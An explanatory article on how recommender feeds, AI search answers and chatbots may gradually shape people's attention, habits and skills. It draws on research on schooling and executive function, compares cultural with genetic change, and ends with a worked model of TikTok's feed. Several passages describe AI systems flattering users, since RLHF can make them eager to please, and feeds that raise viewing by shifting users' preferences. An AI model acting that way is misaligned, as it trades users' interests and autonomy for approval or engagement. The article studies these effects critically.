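# How AI systems gradually change human attention, judgment and skill

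## What gradual steering by AI systems means

Gradual steering is the cumulative effect of many small influences by AI systems on people's behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it. The systems that matter most are the ones people use every day. A recommender system selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what that user will watch or click. Search engines now often show a written answer above their links. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and write on request, using large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. A single video or answer has little effect. The changes that concern researchers build up over months or years of daily use, which is far too short a time for genetic change to play a part.

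On an ordinary weekday, an office worker waiting for her train opens a video app, where a feed picks what she watches and starts the next clip when one ends. At work she types a question about parental leave into a search page, reads the answer at the top and opens none of the pages below it. In the evening she has to tell her sister that she will not lend her money again, so she describes the situation to a chatbot, changes two words in the message it drafts and sends it. Nothing in the day is alarming, and she would probably call all of it help.

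Putting the phone away while the next clip is already playing takes executive control, the capacity to direct attention, hold information in mind, resist impulses and switch between rules in pursuit of a goal. *Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2013), a review of the research, divides this capacity into inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Inhibition includes staying with a task despite the temptation to give up. Executive control takes effort, and continuing an activity takes less effort than changing course, so on a feed with autoplay it is easier to keep watching than to stop.

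After enough mornings at the station, she may open the app out of habit, without a struggle. A habit is an action learned through repetition and done with little deliberation. In *Psychology of Habit*, Wood and Rünger (2016) identify two defining features: a recurring cue triggers the action, and the action does not adjust to short-term changes in what the person wants or gets out of it. So she may open the app even on a morning when she packed a book. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* lists boredom, waiting, fatigue and bedtime among the possible cues for watching short videos. Wood and Rünger add that people tend to infer from how often they do something that they must have meant to do it, which suggests that a habit formed with a feed's help may feel like a preference.

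The search page involves choice architecture, the way a page or product presents options, including their order, the effort each one takes and the default. A default is the option that takes effect, or the answer that appears, if a person does nothing. The office worker can still read the links, but doing so now takes a scroll, several clicks and some comparing, while the default answer appears without any effort. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points to chatbot features such as suggested prompts, autocomplete and recommended follow-up questions, which all make it easier to continue along a line that the software proposes.

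The drafted message is a case of cognitive offloading, or something close to it. Offloading means using an outside aid for mental work while still directing and judging the result, as people do when they write a shopping list or set a reminder. Deskilling means losing a skill one once had because a tool now does the task, and *Brainrot* (2026) uses the word for skills that people lose by relying on generative AI. A person can offload a task in a single evening, and deskilling, if it happens, comes later. A teenager who has never written a difficult message without a chatbot has not been deskilled in this sense, though she may end up just as dependent.

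### Three routes from a system to a person

An AI system can change a person by altering what she practises, by altering which option is easiest, or by taking over the judgment.

People get better at what they repeat, and Diamond treats even executive control as trainable. Someone who spends an hour on a feed practices responding to whatever comes next, and may be giving up an hour of something that would have exercised sustained attention. But the fact that practice improves an ability doesn't prove that a few months without it will weaken that ability in an adult who already has it, so each case needs its own evidence.

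Making one option easiest can change people's behaviour without changing their ability. The office worker can still compare five sources as well as she could last year, but she no longer does. With repetition, choosing the easy option can become a habit. Wood and Rünger describe habits as the response people fall back on unless they have the motivation and the capacity to deliberate, and stress and distraction reduce both. A routine she formed because of one page's layout can carry over to other pages.

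The third route depends on who makes the decision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on mathematics homework, contrasts chatbots with calculators. A student using a calculator still has to work out what to calculate and why, but can hand that reasoning to a chatbot as well. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The office worker was offloading if she had already decided to refuse the loan and wanted help with the wording. She came closer to surrender if she asked whether to refuse and did what the chatbot proposed. Her sister could receive the same message in both cases, so the difference is hard to study from outputs alone.

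One evening with a chatbot can involve all three routes, but their effects should last for different lengths of time once the system is gone. Someone who only took the easiest option should be able to return to her old ways quickly, unless a habit has formed. Someone whose skill has faded needs time to relearn it. Someone who let the system judge for her may keep the belief, or live with the decision, long after the chat ends.

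### How the change spreads through a population

The sister in this example never asked a chatbot for anything, but she has read a refusal in a chatbot's phrasing and may reuse some of it when she refuses something herself. Cultural evolution is the study of how such influences add up to change what a population knows and does, through the creation, transmission and selection of learned behaviour. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that AI systems now affect all three processes.

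Variation is the range of different behaviours, ideas and phrases that exist in a population. Chatbots and image generators add to it by recombining what people have already made. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair. Recommender systems add to variation only indirectly, because people who make videos see which ones get wide distribution and make more like them.

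Transmission is the passing of a behaviour or idea from one person to another, through observation or teaching. Recommender systems change who learns from whom. Some suggest accounts to follow. Others use collaborative filtering, which relies on overlaps between users' tastes. If two people have liked the same films and music, the software offers one of them a book that the other enjoyed. Chatbots affect transmission more directly, because people learn from them much as they would from a teacher. A chatbot can preserve knowledge that would otherwise fade, but it can also pass on the biases of the text it was trained on.

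Selection happens when some variants become common because people adopt them more than others. A feed selects before its users do, by showing each of them a tiny share of what exists. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes this as automated filtering of sources, in which algorithms determine whom to trust. A chatbot also selects when it gives one answer where a library would give twenty. Selection also runs the other way, because people choose among chatbots and rate their answers during training. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) stress the resulting loop, in which ranking algorithms both respond to people's preferences and shape them.

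Brinkmann and colleagues present their list of possible effects as tentative conjectures. Researchers can use the framework to decide where to look for machine influence on culture, but it doesn't estimate how large that influence is.

### Deliberate steering and by-products

A government that orders a platform to demote criticism steers people on purpose, and so does a company that trains a chatbot to favour its own products. Few organisations can do this at scale. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, observe that the most advanced models require capital, computing power and data that a few corporations and states hold, so the power to steer culture lies with those who benefit from steering it. Deliberate steering can also have a good aim. Brinkmann and colleagues discuss feeds that would direct attention to content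 that builds trust between hostile groups.

Other steering is a by-product of pursuing a different goal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) proposes that a platform such as Pinterest, the image-sharing service, should predict a user's next action and also optimise its recommendations for longer-term engagement and retention. That goal does not include the user's attention span. But *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes how a feed optimised for immediate enjoyment could show more and more short, fast, stimulating content, and in time leave users less able to focus on anything long, even if nobody intended it.

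Approval can work in the same way. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this can produce unintended behaviour, including a tendency to please the user. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) raises a related concern that a system optimised to help immediately may undermine what its users can do later. The paper links this to "gradual disempowerment", the displacement of people from participation in society over time.

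*Technohybridism* (2026) cites Keller's account of language change as an invisible-hand process, in which speakers choose their words deliberately but the language changes in ways that none of them chose. An engineer who raises retention by a fraction of a percent may similarly contribute to changes in users that no one chose.

The same design can have both intended and unintended effects. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, a literature review, reports accusations that social media companies build unpredictable rewards into notifications and endless scrolling so that users form a "checking habit". If this is true, the designers intended the habit but may have had no view about whether users read fewer books. It therefore makes sense to ask whether each effect was intended. Lack of intention is also a weak excuse once a company has learned of a side effect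 and kept the design.

### When a change is a harm

Giving up a skill can be a reasonable choice. Plato condemned writing because people would rely on it instead of their memories, yet hardly anyone now thinks that literacy diminished the human mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) uses the examples of writing and the pocket calculator to argue that whether generative AI differs from these earlier tools is an open empirical question. *Brainrot* contrasts the fear of decline with Clark and Chalmers's "extended mind" view, which holds that a tool a person can reliably use is part of her cognitive system, so the person and the tool should be assessed together. This view depends heavily on reliable access, which a person can lose when a subscription lapses, the power fails or she sits an exam.

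Several works try to define the limits of acceptable change. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that offloading does harm when the aid takes over the work through which a task is meant to build skill. Using a chatbot to write an essay defeats the purpose of a writing course, but using it to write a letter to the gas company doesn't raise this problem. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that preferences naturally change and objects to large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system, especially when they leave the person worse off. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* proposes a standard it calls cognitive integrity, the capacity to think and decide autonomously and to act on one's own goals. The standard does not require freedom from outside influence, which no one has.

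These tests can give conflicting results. A surgeon might happily and autonomously let a manual skill lapse, but her patients would need it if the software failed. It seems safer to establish first that a change has occurred, and then to ask whether it is bad and whom it harms.

### Four questions and the evidence they need

Anyone who suspects gradual steering can ask what changed, whether the change lasts once the system is gone, whether it affects people who do not use the system, and whether anyone intended its direction.

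Asking what changed means asking "compared with what?" *Constructive Alignment* gives this a mathematical form. Take a person's expected preferences at time t under the system as it is, and her expected preferences at the same time under some baseline, for instance a system that intervenes as little as possible. The divergence at time t is the distance between the two:

D(t) = d(preferences under the system, preferences under the baseline)

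Adding up D(t) over a period gives the total influence. The paper proposes one limit on that total and another on each step. Both are necessary because gradual steering can stay within the limit at every step and still exceed the limit on the total. Choosing the baseline is the hard part. As Brinkmann and colleagues point out, tools have shaped culture for as long as culture has existed, so there is no untouched population to compare with.

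To find out whether a change lasts, researchers have to take the AI tool away and measure independent performance, meaning how well a person does a task without it. Effects on people who don't use the tool are harder to trace. *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team, predicts that early individual patterns, such as how far people trust AI answers and which mental shortcuts they take, will quickly add up to social and institutional norms. Someone who has never used a chatbot may then work for a manager who expects reports as fast as a chatbot can write them. Guilbeault and colleagues add that whole populations could drift without recognising the source. If so, asking people what has influenced them will reveal little. To judge whether a company intended an effect, researchers need different evidence, such as design documents, stated targets and what the company did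 after it learned of the effect.

Which of these questions a study can answer depends on its design. A survey may find that heavy chatbot users score lower on critical thinking, but this correlation does not show why. Heavy use may have lowered the scores, people who dislike such thinking may use chatbots more, or tiredness may explain both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) therefore does not treat evidence from a single point in time as proof of declining skill. CFG criticizes measures like "screen time" for lumping together different people, content and ways of using a platform, so that a small average effect can hide serious effects on a few people. That is true, but a small average effect is not evidence that anyone was seriously harmed.

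In a short experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the tool. But the experiment covers only an hour or so of an artificial task, and Han and colleagues list the step from short experiments to long-term dynamics among the field's open problems. A long field study follows people in their real work or schooling for months, the timescale on which gradual steering would occur. Over those months the software changes, participants drop out and other things happen in their lives, so without a good comparison group the cause becomes uncertain again. A study that randomly assigned the tool, followed people for months and then took it away would come closest to answering the first two questions together. Even that study would understate the change if people in the comparison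 group picked up new habits from the users around them.

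## How schooling changes thinking faster than genes do

Formal schooling is the best-documented case of a cultural practice that changes how people control their attention and follow rules. Schools were founded to change children's minds, but they are still a useful comparison for AI systems because they change children through daily practice over months and years, as a feed or a chatbot might change its users. Some children still grow up without school, so researchers can also compare people who attended school with people who didn't.

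Psychologists usually call executive control "executive function", and they measure it in children with short games. In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a child sorts picture cards by colour, then the experimenter asks her to sort them by shape. Almost all three-year-olds in industrialised countries keep sorting by colour, while almost all five-year-olds switch. Researchers have often read this change as a sign that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, is maturing, but nearly all of their data come from places where everyone goes to school.

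### Children with and without school

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, gave five common tasks to 283 children in four groups. Two groups were from the Himba, Twa and Zemba, closely related peoples who live in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. One group attended good schools, and the other had never been to school. The third group was Tsimane children in Bolivia, who went to school but typically shared no language with their teachers. The researchers recruited the fourth group at a public science event at the University of Nottingham in the UK.

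Besides sorting cards, the children played a hand game. For 15 rounds they copied the experimenter's fist or open palm, and for another 15 they had to make the opposite gesture. They also repeated lists of unrelated words, first in order and then backwards. In another task, they had two minutes to name as many members of a category, such as animals, as they could.

| | UK | Kunene, schooled | Tsimane, Bolivia | Kunene, unschooled |
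|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 76 | 70 | 73 | 64 |
| Mean age | 7.7 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Schooling | high quality | high quality | limited | none |
| Children over 10 who kept to the first sorting rule | none | 1 of 41 | 6 of 31 | 7 of 20 |
| Correct opposite gestures, compared with UK | – | 1.6 fewer | 1.8 fewer | 3.1 fewer |
| Words repeated in order, compared with UK | – | 1.2 fewer | 0.9 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
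| Category members named, compared with UK | – | 13 fewer | 15 fewer | 15 fewer |

The last three rows adjust for age and sex. Without that adjustment the UK children would have been at a disadvantage, since they were the youngest group.

On the card game, Kroupin and colleagues describe the unschooled Kunene children as 61 times less likely to switch rules than the UK children, the Tsimane children as 43 times less likely, and the schooled Kunene children as 8 times less likely. These figures are odds ratios, which compare the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group, and they sound more dramatic than the raw counts. Of the 20 unschooled children over ten, 13 switched rules. The other seven did not, although they were twice the age at which nearly every UK child does.

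Some differences were of kind as well as degree. All the UK children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order. Most of the children without good schooling could not, even after the experimenters repeated the instructions up to four times with examples. In the original order, 27 of the 76 UK children could repeat more than four words, but only seven of the 207 others could. People can hold roughly four items in working memory without a strategy such as silently rehearsing the list, so the UK children may have had the same raw capacity as the others but a better technique.

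Misunderstanding the rules explains little of this. At least 90% of every group passed the comprehension checks for the card game, and every child passed them for the hand game and the forward word lists. For backward recall, though, the researchers could not tell whether children misunderstood the task or understood it but could not do it.

The contrast between the two Kunene groups is the most informative because the children share so much apart from school. In Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function*, Joseph Henrich, one of the researchers, calls it "a kind of natural experiment" and concludes that the difference is "really about schooling". The paper, however, treats the causal role of schooling as unconfirmed. The children were not randomly assigned to school, and families who live near a school or choose to use it may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

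School attendance also can't explain the whole gap with the UK. In the category task, the difference between UK and schooled Kunene children was at least seven times larger than any difference between schooled Kunene children and the other two groups. A larger vocabulary could explain part of that gap. Kroupin and colleagues also point to "schooled worlds", places where schooling has shaped how parents raise children from birth and where most jobs depend on school skills. If they are right, schooling influences children in these places before they enter a classroom, and would probably influence even a child who never attended school.

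### Do the tests measure control or schooling?

Kroupin and colleagues leave open two interpretations of their results. The first is that executive control is a universal capacity, and the tests measure it together with skills that children learn at school, so a child can fail the card game and still have good control. The second is that executive control is whatever the tests measure, which is how most of the research has treated it in practice. In that case, executive control itself differs between schooled and unschooled populations.

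The first reading fits better with what unschooled children do all day. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings and collect food and firewood, which no one would entrust to a British five-year-old. Kroupin and colleagues argue from this that poor nutrition, stress or genetic differences can't explain the whole pattern, since that would imply a profound delay that the children plainly don't have. They also imagine a Himba psychologist who tests children in Boston by having them guide a herd across a day's pasture. The Boston children would do very badly, but she would be wrong to conclude that they lacked self-control.

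A more sceptical view is that the tests measure only how used people are to being tested. Some differences between schooled and unschooled people disappear with a small change of framing. For example, unschooled adults who reject a logic puzzle because its premises are false can often solve it once the experimenter sets it in an imaginary world. Kroupin and colleagues reply that the children understood the word lists and still recalled fewer words. That is a fair point, but a child can understand an instruction without seeing a reason to try hard, and a herder's child is less used than a UK pupil to strangers asking for pointless lists of words.

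Other researchers published replies in April 2026. In *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026) object that tasks developed in Western settings do not validly measure executive function elsewhere, so low scores there reveal little. Several of these critics have worked on an alternative. In *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)*, Obradović, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used seven countries to test a set of questions that others can adapt to local culture.

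In *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) reanalysed the original data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Scores rose with age in the Bolivian and both Kunene groups, including among children who had never been to school. Among schooled children, those with higher scores also tended to do better in mathematics and reading. Many of these links remained after he accounted for years of schooling, and 17 of the 18 estimates stayed positive. He argues that the links should have disappeared if the tests measured only time spent in school, but he acknowledges that years of attendance are a rough measure of what a child learned at school. His analysis still counts against the extreme claim that the tests measure only schooling.

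In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) replace the choice between universal and culture-specific with a broader notion that includes both. They now ask whether a task's demands resemble those a child faces or will face later, instead of whether the task suits her present way of life. A Himba girl who herds cattle today may enrol in school next year, and then the card game becomes relevant to her. They also mention children in Boston, who increasingly have to manage technology designed to capture their attention. On this view, a change in surroundings can make people's trained skills fit their lives less well without changing their general capacity.

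### How school could train control

Much classroom work resembles tests of executive control. A teacher asks for all the words that begin with B, then for all the words that rhyme with "cat", and the pupil has to drop the first rule because the teacher said so. Outside school, rules usually have visible reasons; a child who brings the goats home before dark can see why. Kroupin and colleagues point out that nearly all standard tests of executive control require people to handle arbitrary information without context, and that schools demand this far more than other settings do. In the 1960s, John Gay and Michael Cole gave a similar sorting task to unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia. All of them sorted the cards once, but 35% did not make a second sort by a different feature and 84% did not make a third, even with unlimited time and explanation.

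Seatwork gives pupils long stretches of practice at staying with a task that someone else has chosen. A pupil who copies out sums for twenty minutes has to ignore her neighbour, keep her place and return to the work each time her attention lapses. The review *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* proposes that schooling, on average, places greater demands on working memory and reasoning than common alternatives such as working or being unemployed. The form of a lesson may matter too. Kroupin and colleagues cautiously suggest that Tsimane children did fairly well at the hand game because their teachers have them repeat rhythms banged out on desks.

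School also delays the reward for effort. The mark comes the next week, the certificate years later, and the job later still. A pupil has to work for rewards she can't yet see, alongside classmates who are mostly doing the same.

Literacy gives people new tools for thinking. Someone who can write a list can check it, reorder it and read it backwards, and may learn to do some of this in their head. Learning to read also changes the brain. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How learning to read changes the cortical networks for vision and language*, scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Some had learned to read in childhood, some as adults, and ten had never learned. Readers responded more strongly to written words in a region on the underside of the left hemisphere, and to speech in an area that processes its sounds. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned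 to read as adults. The study did not follow people as they learned, but the results from the adult learners make it unlikely that childhood circumstances explain all the differences.

Practice alone may not explain how schooling improves executive control. In *Culture, executive functions, and academic achievement*, Cho, Hosseini-Kamkar and colleagues (2023) note that carefully designed experiments have given people massive amounts of practice on tests of executive control without producing improvements that generalise. If executive control worked like a muscle, that practice should have produced broader gains. Cho and colleagues prefer to think of it as a set of skills for reaching goals, which depend on what a person knows, values and expects. A child who wants to play outside but has a mathematics test tomorrow may stay at her desk because her classmates are studying, because she cares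 about the result or because her parents will stop her allowance. On this account, school gives children habits and reasons for using control as well as practice, while a training program on a laptop gives them only practice.

On the same account, an hour of distraction by technology may not erode a person's general control of attention, because an hour of drill does not build it. Technology could more easily change the situations in which a person thinks it normal and worthwhile to concentrate.

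### How much a year of school adds

People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but children with higher scores also stay in school longer. To separate the two effects, *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. Intelligence tests cover more than executive control, but the two overlap in tasks such as working memory. The results are on the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15.

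The studies used three designs. In the first, researchers tested people before their educational paths diverged and again afterwards, often decades later, to see whether those with more education had gained more. Each extra year was associated with a gain of 1.2 points. The second design used laws that kept pupils in school for longer. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, district by district, so researchers could compare young men from districts that had and had not yet made the change. The gain in Norway was 3.7 points per year of school, and the average across all studies of this kind was 2.1. The third design used birthday cut-offs for school entry. Children born just before and just after the cut-off are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of school. The gain in these studies was 5.2 points.

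The largest figure needs the most caution. Many of the cut-off studies used tests of reading, arithmetic and other school subjects. The gain on those tests was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no cut-off study that checked whether the advantage lasted into adulthood.

Even the smallest figure may be too high. One early test measures ability imperfectly, so some of the original difference between people can remain and look like an effect of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection to the estimate for higher education and casts doubt on even a small effect at that stage. The evidence from changes in the law is the most convincing, because pupils did not choose the reform. But it mainly concerns those who would otherwise have left early, and may not apply to people deciding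 whether to take a doctorate.

An independent method gives a figure in the same range. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants linked to longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment and estimates that each extra year raises IQ by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 points.

The gains also seem to last. In the studies with an early test, the benefit of an extra year of school fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83, while the studies of legal changes showed no significant decline with age. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob contrast this with targeted programs such as preschool, whose effects tend to fade by early adulthood. One explanation they offer is that more schooling leads to more complex jobs, which keep the skills in use. If so, part of the apparently permanent effect of school comes from continued practice.

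### Comparing the speeds

Genes change a population's average much more slowly. Animal and plant breeders estimate the change from one generation to the next with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R is the change in the population's average. S, the selection differential, is the average among parents, weighted by how many offspring they have, minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited genetic differences that selection can act on.

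Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.4 and parents score 0.05 standard deviations above the average. The next generation's average then rises by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 IQ points, in about thirty years. A year of school raises a pupil's score by one to five IQ points, which in this example is 3 to 17 times as much as a generation of selection raises the average.

A study from Iceland can replace the invented figure. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with years of education. They compared this score with the number of children that 109,120 Icelanders had. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and men had 0.054 fewer,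 against an average of 2.73. Dividing the first number by the second gives selection differentials of about −0.030 for women and −0.020 for men. The score consists entirely of genetic variants, so these don't need to be multiplied by heritability, and their average gives a change of −0.025 standard deviations per generation. People with higher scores also have their children later, which raises the rate slightly. Kong and colleagues estimate a decline of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. In 2016, Beauchamp had found a similar link between these genes and smaller families among about 20,000 Americans.

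In IQ terms, the measured decline is 0.038 points per decade, or about 0.1 per generation. The genetic score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on education. Assuming the rest behaves in the same way, the decline would be 0.30 points per decade, or nearly 0.9 per generation. Even that is less than the 1.2 points gained from one year of school, according to the lowest estimate from the three study designs. At that rate, selection would take more than 120 years to lower IQ by the 3.7 points that Norwegian pupils gained from one year of school. Meanwhile, measured IQ scores rose by 3.0 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, according to a figure cited by Kong and colleagues. Many researchers attribute this rise to changes in people's social and technological surroundings.

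The comparison is rough. It sets a change in individual pupils against a change in a population's average, and these are comparable only if the whole population gets the extra year. The gains from school may shrink as the years add up, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study that has tested this. Small genetic changes can also accumulate over centuries, while each new class of pupils starts from the beginning.

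The genetic figures also partly reflect environment. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* reports that the link between children's genetic scores for education and their achievement at 16 shrank by 34% after adjustment for their parents' scores, so part of what the scores predict seems to come from the home that parents provide. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* finds that several polygenic scores in the UK shifted by around 5% of a standard deviation over thirty years, but emigration or the choice of volunteers could have produced some of that shift. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions for men and women. Even with these complications, genetic change would still be far slower than change through schooling.

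Habits form faster than school skills. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose a simple behaviour, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, and repeat it daily in the same situation for 12 weeks. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt. These ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The median time to come close to the plateau was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. The upper figure is a projection well beyond the end of the study, and the curve used to estimate these times fitted only about half of the volunteers well. Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, used records of actual behaviour and also found wide variation. They estimated that hospital staff take weeks to form a habit of cleaning their hands, while gym members typically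 take months to form a habit of exercising. Opening an app takes less effort than either, and people may do it dozens of times a day, so it could become automatic sooner, though neither study measured this.

### Whether culture is overtaking genes

Some researchers think that this difference in speed has changed human evolution itself. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, divide the breeder's equation by generation time, G, to get a rate of change that they can compare between genes and culture:

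ΔZ = h²S / G

For genes, G is the time from the birth of parents to the birth of their children, which takes decades. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. The selection differential can also be larger for culture, because learners often choose to copy the most successful people. Heritability is harder to compare. People make more errors copying a skill than cells make copying DNA, but a teacher can correct a pupil's mistakes until the performance matches.

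Waring and Wood conclude that culture now often solves problems before genes can respond, which they call cultural preemption. *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the University of Maine's announcement of their 2025 paper in BioScience, gives eyeglasses, caesarean sections and fertility treatment as examples. These let people live well or have children despite traits that natural selection might once have removed. As a result, people increasingly depend on hospitals, schools and governments. Waring and Wood suggest that in the longer run, survival could depend more on a person's group than on her genes, and human societies could come to resemble single organisms.

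The claim about speed is better supported than the claim about a transition. Waring and Wood propose tracking the transition by measuring how much of people's traits culture explains, as a share of what culture and genes explain together. They admit that separating the two is difficult and perhaps impossible for a trait like cooperation. They also say the transition is far from complete, since genes still strongly influence human traits.

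Rapid cultural change does not mean that genetic evolution has stopped. Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, argued that selection on human genes sped up over the past 40,000 years because larger populations produced more new mutations, and farming, towns and new diets created new pressures. Waring and Wood themselves cite dairy farming, which gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults, so the genes for doing so spread. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* adds evidence of widespread selection from ancient remains. It includes a long-term increase in variants that today predict more years of schooling, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. Selection in preliterate societies could not have favored schooling itself, so the variants must have mattered for something else. Culture can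 therefore change quickly and still redirect genetic selection, which follows over many generations.

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks has extended this reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, which he summarises in an essay that Worldcrunch republished. He compares the possible effects of AI with the domestication of dogs, in which people chased away or killed the more aggressive wolves and changed the species without planning to. If machines carry more of people's memory, he suggests, human brains might evolve to be smaller, which would make births safer. If feeds that provoke anger affect who survives and has children, people might evolve to resist them better. Brooks calls this speculation and says there is a very strong possibility that he is wrong. Any such change would require AI use to affect how many children people have, consistently and over many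 generations, and current systems may not exist in recognisable form for even one generation.

### What one generation can lose

A skill that spreads through teaching can disappear when the teaching stops. If a woman in Kunene learned at school to reverse a list of words, her daughter will not inherit that ability and may grow up without it if the school closes. Cultural change can therefore spread and reverse quickly, whereas a genetic adaptation that took thousands of years to spread does not disappear when teaching stops.

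Some loss may show within a year. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention earlier research on the "summer slide", a drop in children's cognitive performance during the long school holiday. Adults seem better protected, since the benefits of schooling can still be detected in people in their seventies and eighties. If a society stopped practising a school skill, the decline would probably appear first among children who never learned it, while their parents still had it and might not notice.

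This could happen even if schools stayed open. The Tsimane children were enrolled, but they often couldn't understand their teachers, and on the card game they performed more like the unschooled Kunene children than the schooled ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Tsimane and Kunene children also differ in other ways. Still, attendance seems to be a poor substitute for practice, which matters if pupils begin to have a chatbot do their exercises.

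## TikTok's feed and the capacity to pay attention

Seatwork at school gives pupils practice at staying with a task after it has become dull. TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, lets users swipe away a clip that bores them and starts another at once, which gives them practice at moving on. If daily practice at school can change how children control their attention, an hour a day on such a feed might change it too. Public debate tends to merge the claim that the feed keeps people watching longer than they would choose with the claim that it leaves them less able to concentrate once they put the phone down. The evidence that feeds prolong watching is much better than the evidence that they damage concentration.

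### How the feed chooses the next video

TikTok's main page, "For You", plays one video at a time. To choose it, a recommender system takes a pool of candidate videos and predicts how this particular user would respond to each. Ben Smith (2021), in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, reported a simplified version of the scoring formula from an internal company document:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

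Each P is the predicted probability of a response, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the weight the company gives that response. The app plays a high-scoring video and records what the user does, including how long she watches. The system then updates its predictions for her and for people with similar histories, and chooses another video. Someone watching 15-second clips can go through this loop more than 200 times in an hour, while someone who picks a two-hour film makes one choice. According to Smith, the document listed two measures the company wanted to raise: time spent in the app and retention, meaning whether people come back. The document is five years old, and the company may have changed the formula since.

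Users supply most of this information without meaning to. Pressing "like" expresses a preference, but a user who watches a distressing clip to the end may be fascinated, upset or half asleep, and the app records the same viewing time in each case. A system trained on viewing time therefore learns what holds people's attention, which only partly overlaps with what they want to see.

The design of the page then makes it easy to keep watching. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on young people, distinguishes three features of short-video apps: personalised selection, rapid changes from clip to clip, and infinite scroll. Infinite scroll removes the stopping cues that other media have, such as the last page of a newspaper or the credits of a television episode, when a viewer may notice the time. On TikTok there is always another video below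 the current one, and it plays without a tap. A user who wants to stop usually has to do so partway through a video that the system chose because she was likely to watch it.

### When it pays to change what someone likes

The loop described so far only follows a user's tastes. But people often come to like what they see repeatedly, and a system that maximises viewing over a long period can get more viewing from this effect.

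Suppose an app has only two types of video, cooking lessons and prank clips. A user watches a cooking lesson with a probability of 0.5, however often the app shows them. She watches a prank clip with a probability of 0.4 at first, but each one shown raises this by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.8. The expected number of videos she watches is the sum of the probabilities for each video the app shows her.

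| Showing | Chance that she watches B | Expected views so far, only B | Expected views so far, only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 3.85 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 5.40 | 4.50 |

A system that considers only the next video picks A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Showing only B gets fewer views at first, but its expected total matches A's after five showings and is higher from the sixth. After 100 showings, the app can expect 78 views from B, compared with 50 from A. Systems that plan ahead usually discount the future, counting each later view as a fixed fraction of the one before. If this user never leaves, B is the better choice even with fairly steep discounting, for any fraction above about 0.68.

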